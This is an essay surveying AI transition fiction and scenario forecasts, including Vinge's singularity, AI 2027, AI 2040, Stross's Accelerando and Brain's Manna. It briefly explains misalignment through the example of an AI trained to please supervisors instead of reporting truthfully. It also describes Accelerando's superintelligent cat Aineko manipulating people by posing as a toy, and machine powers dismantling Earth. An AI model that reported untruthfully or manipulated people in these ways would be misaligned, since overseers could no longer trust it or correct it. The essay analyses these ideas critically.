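# Fiction and Scenario Forecasts about the Transition to Advanced AI

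## What these stories are and why the middle years are hard to write

Fiction and scenario forecasts about the transition to advanced AI describe the years in which AI disrupts existing work, politics and research, before a new order has settled. They include novels, online stories, and researchers' forecasts written as narratives with dates. They are hard to write because the writer has to say what will happen around machines that may become more intelligent than any author.

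### Present, transition and end state

A story about the future of AI can cover up to three periods, though few writers give all three equal space. The present is the world the story's first readers know. The transition is the years of disruption between that world and a settled one with advanced AI. The end state is the lasting social order that the story shows or implies after the disruption.

Two novelists could write very different books from the same invented history of a port town. In 2028 the harbour authority hands its berth schedule to an AI. By 2034 nobody works on the quays, and by 2070 the townspeople live on a share of the port's earnings and elect a council that decides very little. One novelist might spend four hundred pages on the years from 2028 to 2034, with a crane driver as the main character, and end on the morning she hands in her pass. Readers would learn how the union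 split and what the mayor promised, but would have to guess at 2070. The other might open in 2070 with the crane driver's grandson, comfortable and bored, and cover the end of work on the quays in a line about "the bad years". Readers would then know what the town became, but not how it happened or whether anybody could have changed the outcome.

In AI research, superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Takeoff, which can be short, is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit forecasting group, describes a fictional company that has an AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence by December. The group thought a pace up to about five times slower or faster was also plausible.

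An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended. This can happen because developers train these systems on examples and rewards rather than writing their behaviour line by line. If developers reward a system for reports that please a supervisor, it may learn to please the supervisor rather than report truthfully, and the developers have no dependable way to look inside the system and check.

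### What each form asks a reader to believe

A novelist does not ask readers to believe that the events will happen, so a novel is not refuted if its dates pass without them. Readers can still fairly complain that a character acts without motive or that an imagined economy could not work.

A scenario forecast is a dated narrative of future events that its authors offer as their best guess, backed by estimates. Unlike a novel, it can turn out to be wrong. AI Futures Project said its goal in *AI 2027* was "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". It called the task impossible, comparing it to predicting the course of a third world war, but tried anyway because concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right.

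Calling a detailed story a "best guess" can mislead, because the story is always less likely than any one of its parts. If a plot has ten independent steps and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent. A forecaster can therefore believe every step and still expect the story to be wrong somewhere. Dates can mislead in a similar way. In November 2025 the group added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI when it published, while its median estimates were somewhat later. The estimates and the broad direction of events deserve much more belief than the plot.

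Some scenario writers don't make forecasts. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a set of AI futures from nine yes-or-no questions, including whether AI can greatly speed up its own development and whether governments sign a binding safety agreement. From the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team removed those that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into roughly ten types. The team described the resulting scenarios as "not predictive" and meant them to show policymakers where decisions might matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends using forecasts the same way. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how probable it is, and the report argues that governments should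 prepare for early, powerful AI in the same way. On that view, an official can make good use of *AI 2027* while doubting most of it.

A prescriptive scenario is a dated narrative of what its authors think should happen, rather than what they expect. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published one called *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow the race to superintelligence. The group calls the text "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as "a new prescription", and the blogger Scott Alexander, who had rewritten *AI 2027* in a livelier style, called it "a wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

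The recommendation in *AI 2040* also contains predictions. AI Futures Project does not expect governments to adopt the plan, but it presents the effects in the story as what would happen if they did. In its announcement of *AI 2040*, the group added that the plan is "plausible enough to aim for". A reader can therefore judge separately whether the outcome is good, whether the plan would produce it, and whether governments could be persuaded to try it. If no government tries the plan, the claim about its effects goes untested, which makes a prescriptive scenario harder to prove wrong than a forecast.

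### Vinge's wall

The American novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) gave the best-known account of why such stories are hard to write, a difficulty he first met in his own writing. In 1962, in his last year of high school, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer, but he wrote a preliminary story about a chimpanzee instead. In "Bookworm, Run!", which the magazine *Analog* printed in 1966, the chimpanzee absorbs all the US government's files and nearly outwits the army.

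When Vinge later attempted a story closer to the human version, *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, replied: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge recalled the letter in a note in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001) and concluded that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. A human author can work out what a chimpanzee with a better brain would think, but would struggle to do the same for a person smarter than the author.

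In a January 1983 piece for *Omni* magazine, Vinge turned this rule of craft into a claim about history. He argued that intelligences greater than our own make "realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible". A writer who set a story more than a century ahead, he said, needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* gives the piece as its earliest example of the word in this sense.

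His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids the obstacle differently. Its characters pass through immense stretches of time inside stasis fields, which suspend time for anyone inside. They miss whatever happened to the rest of humanity, and come out to find that everyone else has left Earth "like an abandoned playground", in the words of SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, gives the full argument. Its premise is that technology will soon produce minds more intelligent than any human's, whether through computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that once such minds drive research, progress will speed up, and they will create still more intelligent minds in even less time. The statistician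 I. J. Good had called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s.

Vinge drew a conclusion about foresight from Good's idea of runaway machine intelligence. People predict the future using mental models that assume humans set the pace, and these models fail when that assumption is wrong. The singularity is the point after which superhuman intelligence makes events impossible for present-day people to foresee.

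Vinge thought that hard science fiction writers, who try to extrapolate from real science and technology, were perhaps the first to feel the effect. He wrote that they "felt an opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires might always have belonged to a post-human age, he thought, but now even interplanetary ones did.

How hard a superhuman mind is to write depends on what kind of mind it is. Vinge separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different order. A novelist can manage the fast mind, which resembles a clever person with a year to prepare each reply. Campbell's verdict that nobody can write the story applies only to strong superhumanity, which Vinge argued for by analogy. He suggested that a dog's mind run at enormous speed might still produce no human insight after a thousand years of thought.

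The analogy does not settle much, because humans, unlike dogs, can reason about those more capable than themselves. A novice playing a chess grandmaster cannot name the moves that will beat him, but can confidently predict that he will lose. In the same essay, Vinge described the world after the singularity in general terms, with minds that copy, merge and communicate much faster than speech. He also allowed that the singularity might never come, for instance if computer hardware stopped improving too early. That leaves a narrower claim, which is still a problem for storytellers. People may be able to reason about the broad features of a superhuman world, but not about who does what next and why, which is what a scene consists of.

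### Why the wall stands inside the transition

Takeoff happens during the transition, when AI passes human ability but laws, jobs and armies are still largely unchanged. A settled order, if one comes, comes later. A writer who works forward from the present can therefore rely on ordinary extrapolation for a while, but it fails with much of the disruption still ahead. An author can describe the period before takeoff without having to think like a superintelligence, and Vinge did so in some detail. He wrote that automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, productive employment would shrink to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity", and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster.

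*AI 2027* begins in mid-2025, and within two years its story reaches events that are hard to predict. The AI Futures Project considered its account through 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because for those years it could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores in straight lines. On its *About Us* page, the group names April 2027 as the last period that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". In the story, that is one month after the fictional company's programming breakthrough and eight months before superintelligence.

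The group also starts its tabletop exercise in that month. This is a role-playing game in which people act as governments, companies or AIs to explore how events might unfold. Players have reached very different results from the same opening. In some games governments leave the leading company in charge, and in a few the crisis grows into a world war.

The group loses confidence there partly for Vinge's reasons. AI that speeds up AI research makes trends compound, which is the early stage of the runaway he described. But the group also expects that after April 2027 major governments "will consider extreme moves", and a frightened president is hard to predict even without a superhuman mind involved. Prediction therefore gets harder long before Vinge's wall, when nothing beyond human understanding exists yet.

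Its position also depends on the pace of events. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, and the two governments delay it by ten years. The delay is meant to make the world safer, but it also adds a decade in which humans make the decisions and an author can follow them.

A writer can avoid depicting the transition by ending the story before it or starting well after it. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry lists several novels that build up the strain of approaching change and end before takeoff, including David Marusek's *Counting Heads* (2005). Every character remains intelligible, but the reader never learns how things turned out. Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) is set well after its AI singularity, which leaves room to describe a world with its own politics and customs, but not much to explain how it came about.

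The remaining option is to narrate the whole transition, usually through the experience of people or institutions that stay human. Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), in which engineered cells transform humanity, uses people who are immune to the change. Stross uses characters who keep their essential humanity even as they copy their minds into computers. This approach preserves the chain of cause and effect, but readers see the most powerful actors mainly through their effects on everyone else.

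Novelists can also avoid this difficulty by inventing something that keeps technology from advancing too far. In an interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, in *Vernor Vinge* (2003), Vinge mentioned two such devices: an enormous disaster that throws technology back, and the invented physics of his space operas, which limits progress in parts of the galaxy. Forecasters can include a disaster only if they think one is likely, and they cannot change the physics.

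### Five works about the middle years

Five works from 2001 to 2026 show how differently writers have handled the transition. Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2001–2005) follows one family through a century of accelerating technological change. Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003) starts with a fast-food worker managed by a computer program, then compares two societies that depend on the same machines. Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) is about climate change, not AI, but it is a full-length attempt to narrate a slow transition through institutions. *AI 2027* (2025) is a forecast of takeoff with two alternative endings. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), from the same group, is a proposal, written as a story, for a slower takeoff.

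These writers have a strong reason to focus on the transition, because it contains most of the decisions that people alive now could still influence. But extrapolation becomes unreliable in those years, and a long account of how the old world ends can leave little space for the world people would have to live in afterward.

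## Accelerando (2001–2005): a century of change told through one family

*Accelerando* is a science fiction novel by the British writer Charles Stross. It follows three generations of the Macx family from Amsterdam in roughly the 2010s, through the arrival of superhuman intelligence, to a colony near another star several centuries later. The title is the musical term for speeding up. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* entry on Stross calls the book "the fullest attempt yet in sf" to show what a singularity would do to human life. The novel won the 2006 Locus Award for best science fiction novel.

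### Nine magazine stories

Stross worked as a software developer in the 1990s and has traced the book to his time at a fast-growing company during the dot-com boom. He wrote the first story, "Lobsters", in 1998. *Asimov's Science Fiction* published it in June 2001 and eight more stories by December 2004, and Ace Books published all nine as a novel in July 2005. Science fiction readers call a novel assembled from existing stories a fix-up. In the acknowledgements to *Accelerando*, Stross (2005) wrote that the book took him five years, "a personal record".

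The stories' magazine origin explains much of their form. Each one had to make sense to subscribers who had missed earlier instalments, so it needed a fresh situation and a quick account of how the world had changed. The Stone City's *Accelerando* (2005), a blog review, points out that the stories correspond to decades of the twenty-first century and that the first few draw heavily on matching chapters of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book of predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. A review on the website Fourmilab also describes the scenario as essentially Kurzweil's. Stross therefore had a ready-made timetable, to which he added the story of one family.

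The novel has three parts, "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity", each containing three stories. Each part centres on a different member of the family.

### Manfred and the tax collector

The first three stories cover about eight years early in the century. Manfred Macx thinks up business ideas, patents them and gives them away. Grateful clients pay for his hotel suite and flights, so he hardly ever needs money. Everyone else still needs it, but companies are beginning to operate without people. The companies formed from Microsoft's breakup create and trade subsidiaries so fast that a tax demand arrives after the subsidiary it was meant for no longer exists. Manfred later builds his own web of companies, which own one another and follow rules written in a programming language.

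The first story raises the question of who counts as a person. Manfred gets a phone call from what claims to be a Russian AI that wants to defect. The callers turn out to be the uploaded minds of spiny lobsters, whose nervous systems researchers have copied into software neuron by neuron. He finds the lobsters work running an automated factory in space, and the deal sets a legal precedent for uploaded minds. Manfred is already partly software too. When a thief in Edinburgh steals the glasses that hold much of his memory, he no longer knows why he is in the city. Apart from the lobsters' small outposts, nobody has yet altered the solar system.

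Manfred's relationship with Pamela drives the plot. She works for the US tax authority, which doesn't believe anyone can live as he does without hiding an income. At the end of "Lobsters", Pamela forces sex on him to make him marry her. The next story begins three years later, when she is pursuing him through the divorce courts and their daughter, Amber, is a frozen embryo. Stross also uses their quarrel to dramatise the question of whether a state can tax a gift economy, which would be hard to do through a policy debate.

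### Amber and the custody fight

The second group runs from the 2030s to the 2050s. Amber, now in her early teens, has grown up with implants and does about half her thinking on processors outside her skull. Her mother, Pamela, disapproves and takes her to a psychiatrist. Amber calls her father, who helps devise an escape in which she becomes the legal slave of a shell company in Yemen and joins a young crew mining one of Jupiter's moons. Pamela then asks an imam, Sadeq, to rule against her daughter under Islamic law. Amber puts herself beyond her mother's legal reach by founding a state in Jupiter orbit, with herself as queen.

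Meanwhile, cheap anti-ageing drugs have ruined the insurance industry, which depended on people falling ill and dying, and stock markets collapse in a crash that lasts about fifty hours. By the 2050s, some corporations are conscious and hunt one another across the network. Machines have taken Mercury apart and turned it into a cloud of computers around the sun. Hundreds of millions of people have moved their minds into software, while billions refuse.

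Amber and 62 companions send uploaded copies of themselves to a brown dwarf, a dim failed star about three light years away, in a computer the size of a Coke can. The original Amber stays at Jupiter. The travellers find an alien communications router, and beyond it the remains of a civilisation that rebuilt its planets as computers and then vanished. Scavengers and predatory corporations live in the ruins, and some of them try to use the visitors as currency. Amber has seen her own solar system's future before she gets home, because this is, as Kirkus Reviews observes, what a singularity inevitably leads to in the novel's universe.

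### Sirhan and the bailiffs

The copies return in the 2070s. By then, the original Amber and Sadeq are dead. Their son, Sirhan, is an adult living in a city that floats in Saturn's atmosphere, and he has to deal with the copy of his mother, who has never met him. Manfred, Pamela and Manfred's second wife, Annette, all still exist in some form.

The returning crew are bankrupt. A system called Economics 2.0 has replaced capitalism in the inner solar system, and nobody can take part in it without surgery that removes much of what makes them human. Software bailiffs arrive to repossess Amber and Aineko, the family's robot cat. The family escapes by releasing an alien con artist into the new economy, which keeps the bailiffs busy.

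By the 2080s the powers of the inner system, which the refugees call the Vile Offspring, are preparing to dismantle Earth. They also send Saturn a stream of "resimulated" people, reconstructions of the historical dead with invented memories. The family quarrel widens into an election over whether to flee. Amber stands for the party that wants to leave, and her campaign makes millions of copies of her so that each can talk to a single voter, but she loses. The lobsters from the first story then offer passage out to anyone who wants it.

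### How Stross skips the decades

Most of the change happens between the stories. The second story is set three years after the first, and the third five years after that. The next gaps are roughly a decade each. About twenty years pass between the sixth story and the seventh, during which Sirhan grows up, the first Amber dies and capitalism ends. The last gap covers more time than the rest of the book. Stross measures it in gigaseconds, or billions of seconds, each about 32 years. When the final story begins, humans have lived near the brown dwarf for some ten gigaseconds, or more than three centuries.

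An ordinary family saga has to replace its cast every generation, but uploading lets Stross keep the older characters as he adds new ones. The couple who fought over taxes in the 2010s can still be fighting in the 2070s. Copying also lets him give one character, Amber, two lives. One version of her stays through the upheaval and dies, while the other comes home as a stranger who, like the reader, needs everything explained to her.

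Stross gets his characters past the unimaginable years by sending Amber and her crew on a long business trip by starship, where Vinge used stasis fields. Change in the solar system is fastest while they are away, and Stross mentions the decisive event only in passing. While the crew is in trouble light years from home, he writes, "the damnfool human species has finally succeeded in making itself obsolete". He sets a later passage one gigasecond after the singularity, which would put the event in the 2050s, but adds that nobody is sure when it happened or whether it did.

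The summary passages between scenes usually begin with a mock greeting such as "Welcome to the eve of the third decade". *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reprints them in order, and without the family scenes they read like a chronicle. In the second story, Stross writes that the microprocessors made each day have as much thinking power as the babies born each day. He then tracks the solar system's computing power per gram of its mass, so readers can see how steep the growth is without following the engineering. The figure passes one million instructions per second per gram in the 2030s and reaches about one billion in the 2040s.

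The start of Sirhan's section shows what this method leaves out. Stross mentions in one sentence that a trade empire run from Hong Kong has collapsed along with capitalism, because of "a bunch of superior deterministic resource allocation algorithms" known as Economics 2.0. He doesn't have to invent the people who wrote the algorithms, the first bank or government to trust them, the fate of wages and pensions, or any attempt to stop the change, though another novelist could have spent a whole book on these. He goes straight on to the dismantling of the planets and to a thousand new intelligent species, some of them demanding equal rights, and then to Amber's debts.

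This lets the story move very quickly, but the reader can't check whether one state of the world could really have led to the next. The summary for the 2040s covers a nuclear war between India and Pakistan in two sentences, one of them mostly about how foreign satellites stopped the missiles. The reader can only accept or reject the claim that the war happened and most people survived it.

The scenes are just as dense. In a review, the blogger lethargic_man calls the technique "crammed prose" and traces it to Bruce Sterling's 1980s novel *Schismatrix*. Stross will give half a sentence to an idea that could carry a whole story, so the reader shares some of Manfred's trouble keeping up.

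Domestic law works well in such a story because each dispute depends on a definition. A tax case depends on what counts as income, and a custody case on when a child with a rebuilt mind becomes an adult. Debt and inheritance become strange once people can be copied. On Saturn, a resimulated person may take the dead original's name but has no claim to the original's property. Stross can introduce a rule like this in a line because readers already understand family quarrels over wills.

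### What remains for humans

The book's most detailed picture of a settled society is a leaflet for newcomers to Saturn, who have no skills that anyone will pay for. Food, housing, clothing and monster trucks are free. Anyone able to ask for citizenship can have it, murderers must pay for their victims' new bodies, and the law forbids limited liability companies. A superhuman intelligence runs the city because it happens to like human company. The leaflet describes the place as richer than anything a newcomer has heard of, but "a poverty-stricken backwater compared to its neighbors".

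This seemingly tolerable arrangement lasts for only one story. The Vile Offspring need matter for their computers, and the people who understand this agree that they must flee and argue only about how far. In the last story, humans live in artificial habitats around the brown dwarf, between stars that greater minds have claimed. They have families and tribes, a network of wormholes, and a place called New Japan, whose designers knew the original mainly from cartoons and tourist videos. These humans would be mostly recognisable to their grandparents. The narrator remarks that not being too intelligent seems to have advantages.

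Readers have disagreed about whether even this much could survive. The LessWrong post calls the story unrealistically optimistic and argues that humans probably wouldn't last, because a single expansionist power could threaten all the matter within reach. A commenter replied that, as he remembered the novel, the superintelligences trade so fast that anyone who leaves the crowded centre is ruined, and a distant star isn't worth claiming because the economy will have changed beyond recognition before a probe arrives. He wasn't convinced by this explanation, and suggested that a chain of short contracts, each deriving its value from the next, could make a distant asset worth money today. If he is right, the novel's economics don't explain why the humans around the brown dwarf survive.

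In a 2013 post on his blog, Stross described humanity's situation in *Accelerando* as dire. He wrote that "horrible things are happening" behind what looks like a cheerful book about technology. Most people die, and the Vile Offspring bring some of them back in mutilated form. Competition becomes so extreme that humans end up as "a fat, slow-moving, tasty resource – like the dodo".

Stross also identified the narrator as Aineko. In the online discussion *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky*, Stross (2003) had explained the name as a pun that combines Aibo, Sony's robot dog, with the Japanese word for cat. The pet is a superintelligence that has learned that people are easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a toy. In a reply under *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, he wrote that the survivors in the last chapter are simulations that Aineko runs for its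 own purposes.

The text supports part of this. The final summary calls the human settlement an "infestation" and describes death as a loss of "state coherency", terms a human narrator would not use. The simulation is harder to find in the text. The description of New Japan treats its inhabitants as living people. The LessWrong author knew the book well enough to edit its summaries into a continuous account, but admitted missing or forgetting the point.

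### Reception and Stross's later views

Critics have often preferred the beginning of the book. Glenn (2022), in *HADRON AGE SF (42)*, found the first three stories knotty and full of jargon and thought the book then went off at a tangent. Blogcritics' *Book Review* admired the ideas but said the novel could drag, partly because it joins nine separate works. In eamag's *Accelerando (2005)* (2026), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, one reader thought the first three stories might be the best thing Stross had written, and that the book slowed down and became more like conventional space adventure as it moved away from the present. Another enjoyed each section a little less than the one before.

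The stories decline for a good reason. In the early ones, the cleverest character in a scene is usually a person, and the world is close enough to the reader's own for each distortion to be funny. Later, the cleverest characters have motives that no human can follow. This is Vinge's difficulty again, and it means Stross has to focus on people who are running away from these characters. Kirkus Reviews disagreed with the complaint about form and found the stories more exhilarating as a novel than separately. That is plausible too, since the lobsters' return in the eighth story means little to anyone who hasn't read the first.

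In the same 2026 discussion, several readers thought the early stories had come true. They compared the software helpers that Manfred sends off to do research with the AI agents they were using themselves. Stross joined in under the username cstross. He said the direction of events had been obvious in the late 1990s and objected to anyone calling the book optimistic or pro-AI, because by the end "our entire species is extinct". One reader disagreed with him, arguing that if he had meant the ending as a dystopia, he should have shown that the simulated people were damaged or incomplete. Another had loved the book's futurism when young and realised it was a tragedy only on rereading it fifteen or twenty years later.

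Stross has changed his mind about the technology. In an interview from the time of publication, which Glenn quotes, he assumed nanotechnology would be mature by the late twenty-first century and saw no real practical obstacle to connecting brains directly to computers. By 2025 he was calling belief in the singularity a reworking of Christianity without the god, and he was writing a novel with no singularity, where nobody can upload a mind.

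Stross has also been critical of present-day AI. In his 2025 LessWrong comments, he called it a "hype bubble" and was fairly certain it would burst within months, which had not happened by late 2026. *August 2026 AI links* (2026), a web page of excerpts, quotes a blog post in which he says he sees "no reason to credit LLMs with sentience". He regards LLMs (large language models, the systems behind chatbots) as devices that associate words with no connection to the things the words refer to. These views don't count for or against the novel, in which the danger comes less from machine consciousness than from competition that nobody can opt out of. On Hacker News he said he was no fan of late-stage capitalism and hated what technology had turned into.

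### What the family shows and hides

The family gives the book a continuity that its summaries could not. A reader who has followed Manfred since Amsterdam has a fixed point for judging each new world, and cares about the legal standing of uploaded minds because Amber is one. The family also lets the reader see how every change hurts someone. Economics 2.0, for example, becomes concrete when its bailiffs come for a mother who has just met her son.

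But the Macxes are unusual. Hachette UK's *Accelerando* (2024), the publisher's page for the novel, calls them a "brilliant clan". Manfred knows financiers and a former Italian minister, and his daughter rules a state before she is grown up. They can always reach the next refuge. Billions of people in the book have no such connections, and Stross mostly leaves them to the summaries, where they "cower in gated communities and hill forts" and mistake the acceleration for a collapse, though for many of them it presumably was one. None of them is the lead in any of the stories, so the reader never finds out what they knew or whether they had any choice.

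Institutions fare little better. Tax authorities and courts appear when they threaten a member of the Macx family. The World Health Organization somehow becomes an immune system for the whole planet and contains a million outbreaks of runaway machines. This may be the most successful act of government in the novel, but it gets only about a sentence. Readers learn very little from *Accelerando* about how a society might steer through such a transition, because attempts to do so either fail or happen out of sight.

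The focus on one family may also explain why so many people missed the horror. Stross kills most of humanity in the background, while the same few characters keep reappearing, sometimes in new bodies. Readers tend to judge how a story turned out by what happened to the characters they know, and the Macxes, or beings with their memories, are still there at the end.

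## Manna (2003): automation seen by a fast-food worker, and two societies built on the same machines

Marshall Brain's *Manna* is a short novel about an American who loses his livelihood to automation and then moves to Australia, where shareholders jointly own similar machines. Brain (1961–2024), who founded the website HowStuffWorks, published its eight chapters free online. Readers were sharing the link by 31 August 2003, when *robotic doom?* (giblfiz, 2003), a post on a discussion forum, quoted the opening. The narrator, Jacob, is fifteen and works in a burger restaurant when the story begins. In *Accelerando*, people like him appear mostly in the summaries between scenes.

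Brain promises a "step-by-step walk through of the robotic transition" on the book's contents page. The American half can go step by step partly because its machines are not very clever. Manna is a program running on a PC in the back of a restaurant, and a reader can follow everything it does, so Vinge's difficulty hardly arises.

### The manager in the headset

Like many fast-food chains, Burger-G has some restaurants that are clean and friendly and others that are badly managed, and one bad visit can put a customer off the whole chain. The company hires a consultant to write software that will replace the managers, and tests it in Cary, North Carolina.

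The program uses data from the cash registers and the time clock to predict when a bin will fill up and to track who is working. Customers press help buttons to report a dirty toilet. A synthesised voice then gives each worker one small step at a time through a headset, such as putting out the wet-floor cone or fetching the mop, and the worker says "OK" to get the next one. Afterwards the program may send a colleague to inspect the work.

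Jacob finds this creepy for a day or so and then easy. The voice never shouts, and the shifts go by quickly. His father, an airline pilot, is appalled and tells him, "You are the eyes and hands for this robot." The managers lose their jobs before the cooks do because much of a manager's work is scheduling and giving instructions. The program can do that with data it already has, but it cannot see a spill or lift a bag of rubbish.

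Burger-G cuts more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers and saves nearly $100 million a year, or about $33,000 per job. Better scheduling and faster work by the remaining staff save an even larger $150 million. These workers' performance nearly doubles, but Brain mentions a raise only for the chain's founder. Burger-G's executives chose to adopt the software, but other employers of low-paid staff then have to install similar systems to keep their costs competitive.

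### Shared records and the minimum wage

Later versions of the software do more of a manager's job. Version 2.0 phones workers and calls in replacements. Version 3.0 can fire people. When a friend of Jacob's is late for the third time, he works for half an hour before the voice sends him to the back of the store, where a guard is waiting with the paperwork. Version 4.0 compares workers' speed on each task with an industry average and tells slow workers that they are "lagging".

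The decisive change comes when the systems begin to exchange records. Any employer can look up how punctual, quick and tidy an applicant was in earlier jobs, and a worker with a poor record soon cannot find another job. Workers also lose their jobs if they refuse too many calls to come in at short notice, so they stop refusing, and printed schedules become useless.

Wages then fall to the legal minimum. Workers can usually ask for more money if they have somewhere else to go, but here every likely employer uses the same software and offers the same pay, and many unemployed people are ready to take any vacancy. Brain implies that employers don't bid for the best workers, even though shared records would identify them, because a worker who only follows instructions is easy to replace, however good she is. This argument is more convincing for mopping floors than for surgery, which the software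 also takes over by dividing each operation among technicians who do one part of it. Nobody in the story tries to outlaw the exchange of records.

### Robots and terrafoam

About a decade after the first installation, cheap machine vision lets robots do the physical work. Brain describes a university team that links 1,000 games consoles into a $500,000 machine able to interpret what a camera sees. A chip company later does the same with an $8,000 module, less than a year's full-time pay at the 2003 US federal minimum wage. Hundreds of manufacturers build robots around it, and Burger-G tests its first fully robotic restaurant on the original site in Cary, where the program now gives its instructions to machines.

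Employers switch to the new robots, again to save money. About half of American workers hold low-paid service jobs that suit the robots, and Jacob remarks that "no one had really thought about the effects of the transition". When the next chapter opens, he is already living in government housing.

The government has stopped paying welfare in cash because a room and meals cost less. It houses the unemployed in windowless brown cubes of terrafoam, a cheap building material made by foaming and firing clay. Each cube is 417 feet on each side and originally held 76,800 people in five-by-ten-foot rooms. The authorities are doubling that number with bunk beds. Robots serve acceptable food and keep everything clean, but they politely turn back anyone who walks too far and sedate those who persist.

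Jacob stays employed longer than most people, first as a teacher and then as a school administrator. When he loses his job, the network already has records showing that he has no savings, no spouse and no friend who will take him in, and a robotic bus is waiting outside. Brain explains in two paragraphs why nobody can change this. The rich control the government and the army, only candidates they support can get on the ballot, and constant surveillance lets the police arrest protesters before they gather.

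Brain describes the early steps toward this society in detail but leaves out the politics. Jacob's friend Burt puts their childhoods about fifty years back, so several decades pass between the arrival of the robots and the scene in the dormitory. Americans lost any real vote in that time, and the book includes no election, court case or failed reform to show how. The economics also become less clear. Burger-G grew by selling to the middle class, and people in terrafoam have no money for burgers. A character later admits that the American economy shrank, but Brain doesn't say what happened to the companies that had automated to serve middle-class customers.

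### The Australia Project

Burt asks Jacob how he would design a better society, and Jacob replies, "I have no idea." Back in their room, two well-dressed women, Linda and Cynthia, are sitting on a bunk. Years earlier, Jacob's father bought him two shares in a corporation, 4GC, which entitle him and one other person to live in Australia. Jacob gives the second share to Burt, and they leave the same day. The American robots let them go because their departure leaves the robots fewer people to feed.

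The founder, Eric Renson, came from the open-source movement, whose programmers write software that anyone may use for free. He saw Manna in its early days, tried to fight it and gave up. Linda explains the idea he had instead, which was that robots could turn raw materials and sunlight into food, clothes, buildings and more robots, with nobody to pay at any stage. Goods would then cost nothing to a community that owned the land, the energy and the first robots.

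Some things are still scarce, including the power available on a given day, so every resident gets 1,000 credits a week. Cynthia's outfit costs six credits, and most housing costs between 100 and 500. Nobody can earn more, and nobody needs to work. Credits also help decide what the robots build. When millions of people wanted to visit a hotel in orbit, they pledged their credits and the robots built space elevators. A designer can put a new style of shirt in the catalogue, and it doesn't matter whether three people or a million want it.

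Newcomers must sign nine core principles. Everyone is equal, residents reuse every object, and nobody is anonymous or owns anything. Members must tell the truth, do no harm and obey the rules. The last two principles, "Live your life" and "Better and better", commit the project to personal freedom and constant innovation. Because nobody is anonymous, the system logs a resident's walk to the park, and if a neighbour looks up who passed the house, the system logs that search too.

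### A computer in the spine

Residents use an implanted computer called Vertebrane to reach the network. Surgeons replace three vertebrae in the neck and route the spinal cord and the main sensory nerves through the implant. Linda can talk silently to a friend, or see arrows on a wall that are invisible to everyone else. The implant can also exercise her body while she reads.

It records everything she senses and does. Robots called referees watch this feed, and if someone runs at another person with a raised bat, a referee disconnects the attacker's brain from his muscles and takes over his body. The authorities then detain and retrain him. Jacob is uneasy as soon as Linda mentions voices, and she insists that the system is nothing like Manna because the user is always in control. Brain strengthens her case by having her say that Manna punishes slow workers through a shock collar, which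 the American chapters never mention.

The two systems have more in common than Linda admits. Both monitor people continuously, and both societies use robots that can overpower anyone who breaks a rule. Her better argument is about who owns the machines and who makes the rules. When Jacob asks where the rules come from, she answers, "We make them. Everyone is involved." Jacob's orientation covers the subject for nearly a week, but the reader never learns how a vote works or what happens to those who lose one, and no character refuses the implant.

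Jacob also asks what would stop someone from seizing the system and turning its users into zombies. Linda, who says she isn't an engineer, replies that the machines learn and judge for themselves instead of blindly running programs, and that their moral code is stricter than most people's. She is in effect promising that the AI is aligned, but Brain doesn't explain how its makers achieved that.

About half the population are "Vites", who live almost entirely in virtual worlds while the implant feeds and washes their bodies. Burt becomes one. Researchers expect to be able to keep a Vite's brain alive on a rack soon, in a space of 2.5 litres. The other half are "Peas", who prefer the physical world. Jacob chooses a village modelled on colonial Williamsburg, where he builds a house by hand, makes clay pots and acts as a grandfather to dozens of children. In the closing pages, Jacob often leaves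 the implant idle for days and describes his life as perfect.

### How Renson got the land, the money and the votes

Brain spends four chapters, nearly three fifths of the book, on the good society in Australia, but he says very little about how anyone built it. Linda and Cynthia cover the founding in three short paragraphs, about one percent of the text. Jacob later sits through two days of presentations that include the project's history, but he summarizes them as a plan to create something as close to heaven as possible.

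In Linda and Cynthia's account, Renson raised a trillion dollars by selling a billion shares at $1,000 each. He paid $250 billion for 1.5 million square miles of the outback, about half the continent, at roughly $260 an acre. He bought mines and companies around the world, built automated factories, and made a billion people self-sufficient for about $600 billion. The citizens of Australia later decided to merge with the project.

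Getting the land is the easiest part to believe, since governments do sell remote land. But a buyer normally remains subject to the country's laws and taxes, and Brain says only that Renson formed a "partnership" with the Australian government. He doesn't mention the people already living there, many of them Aboriginal Australians.

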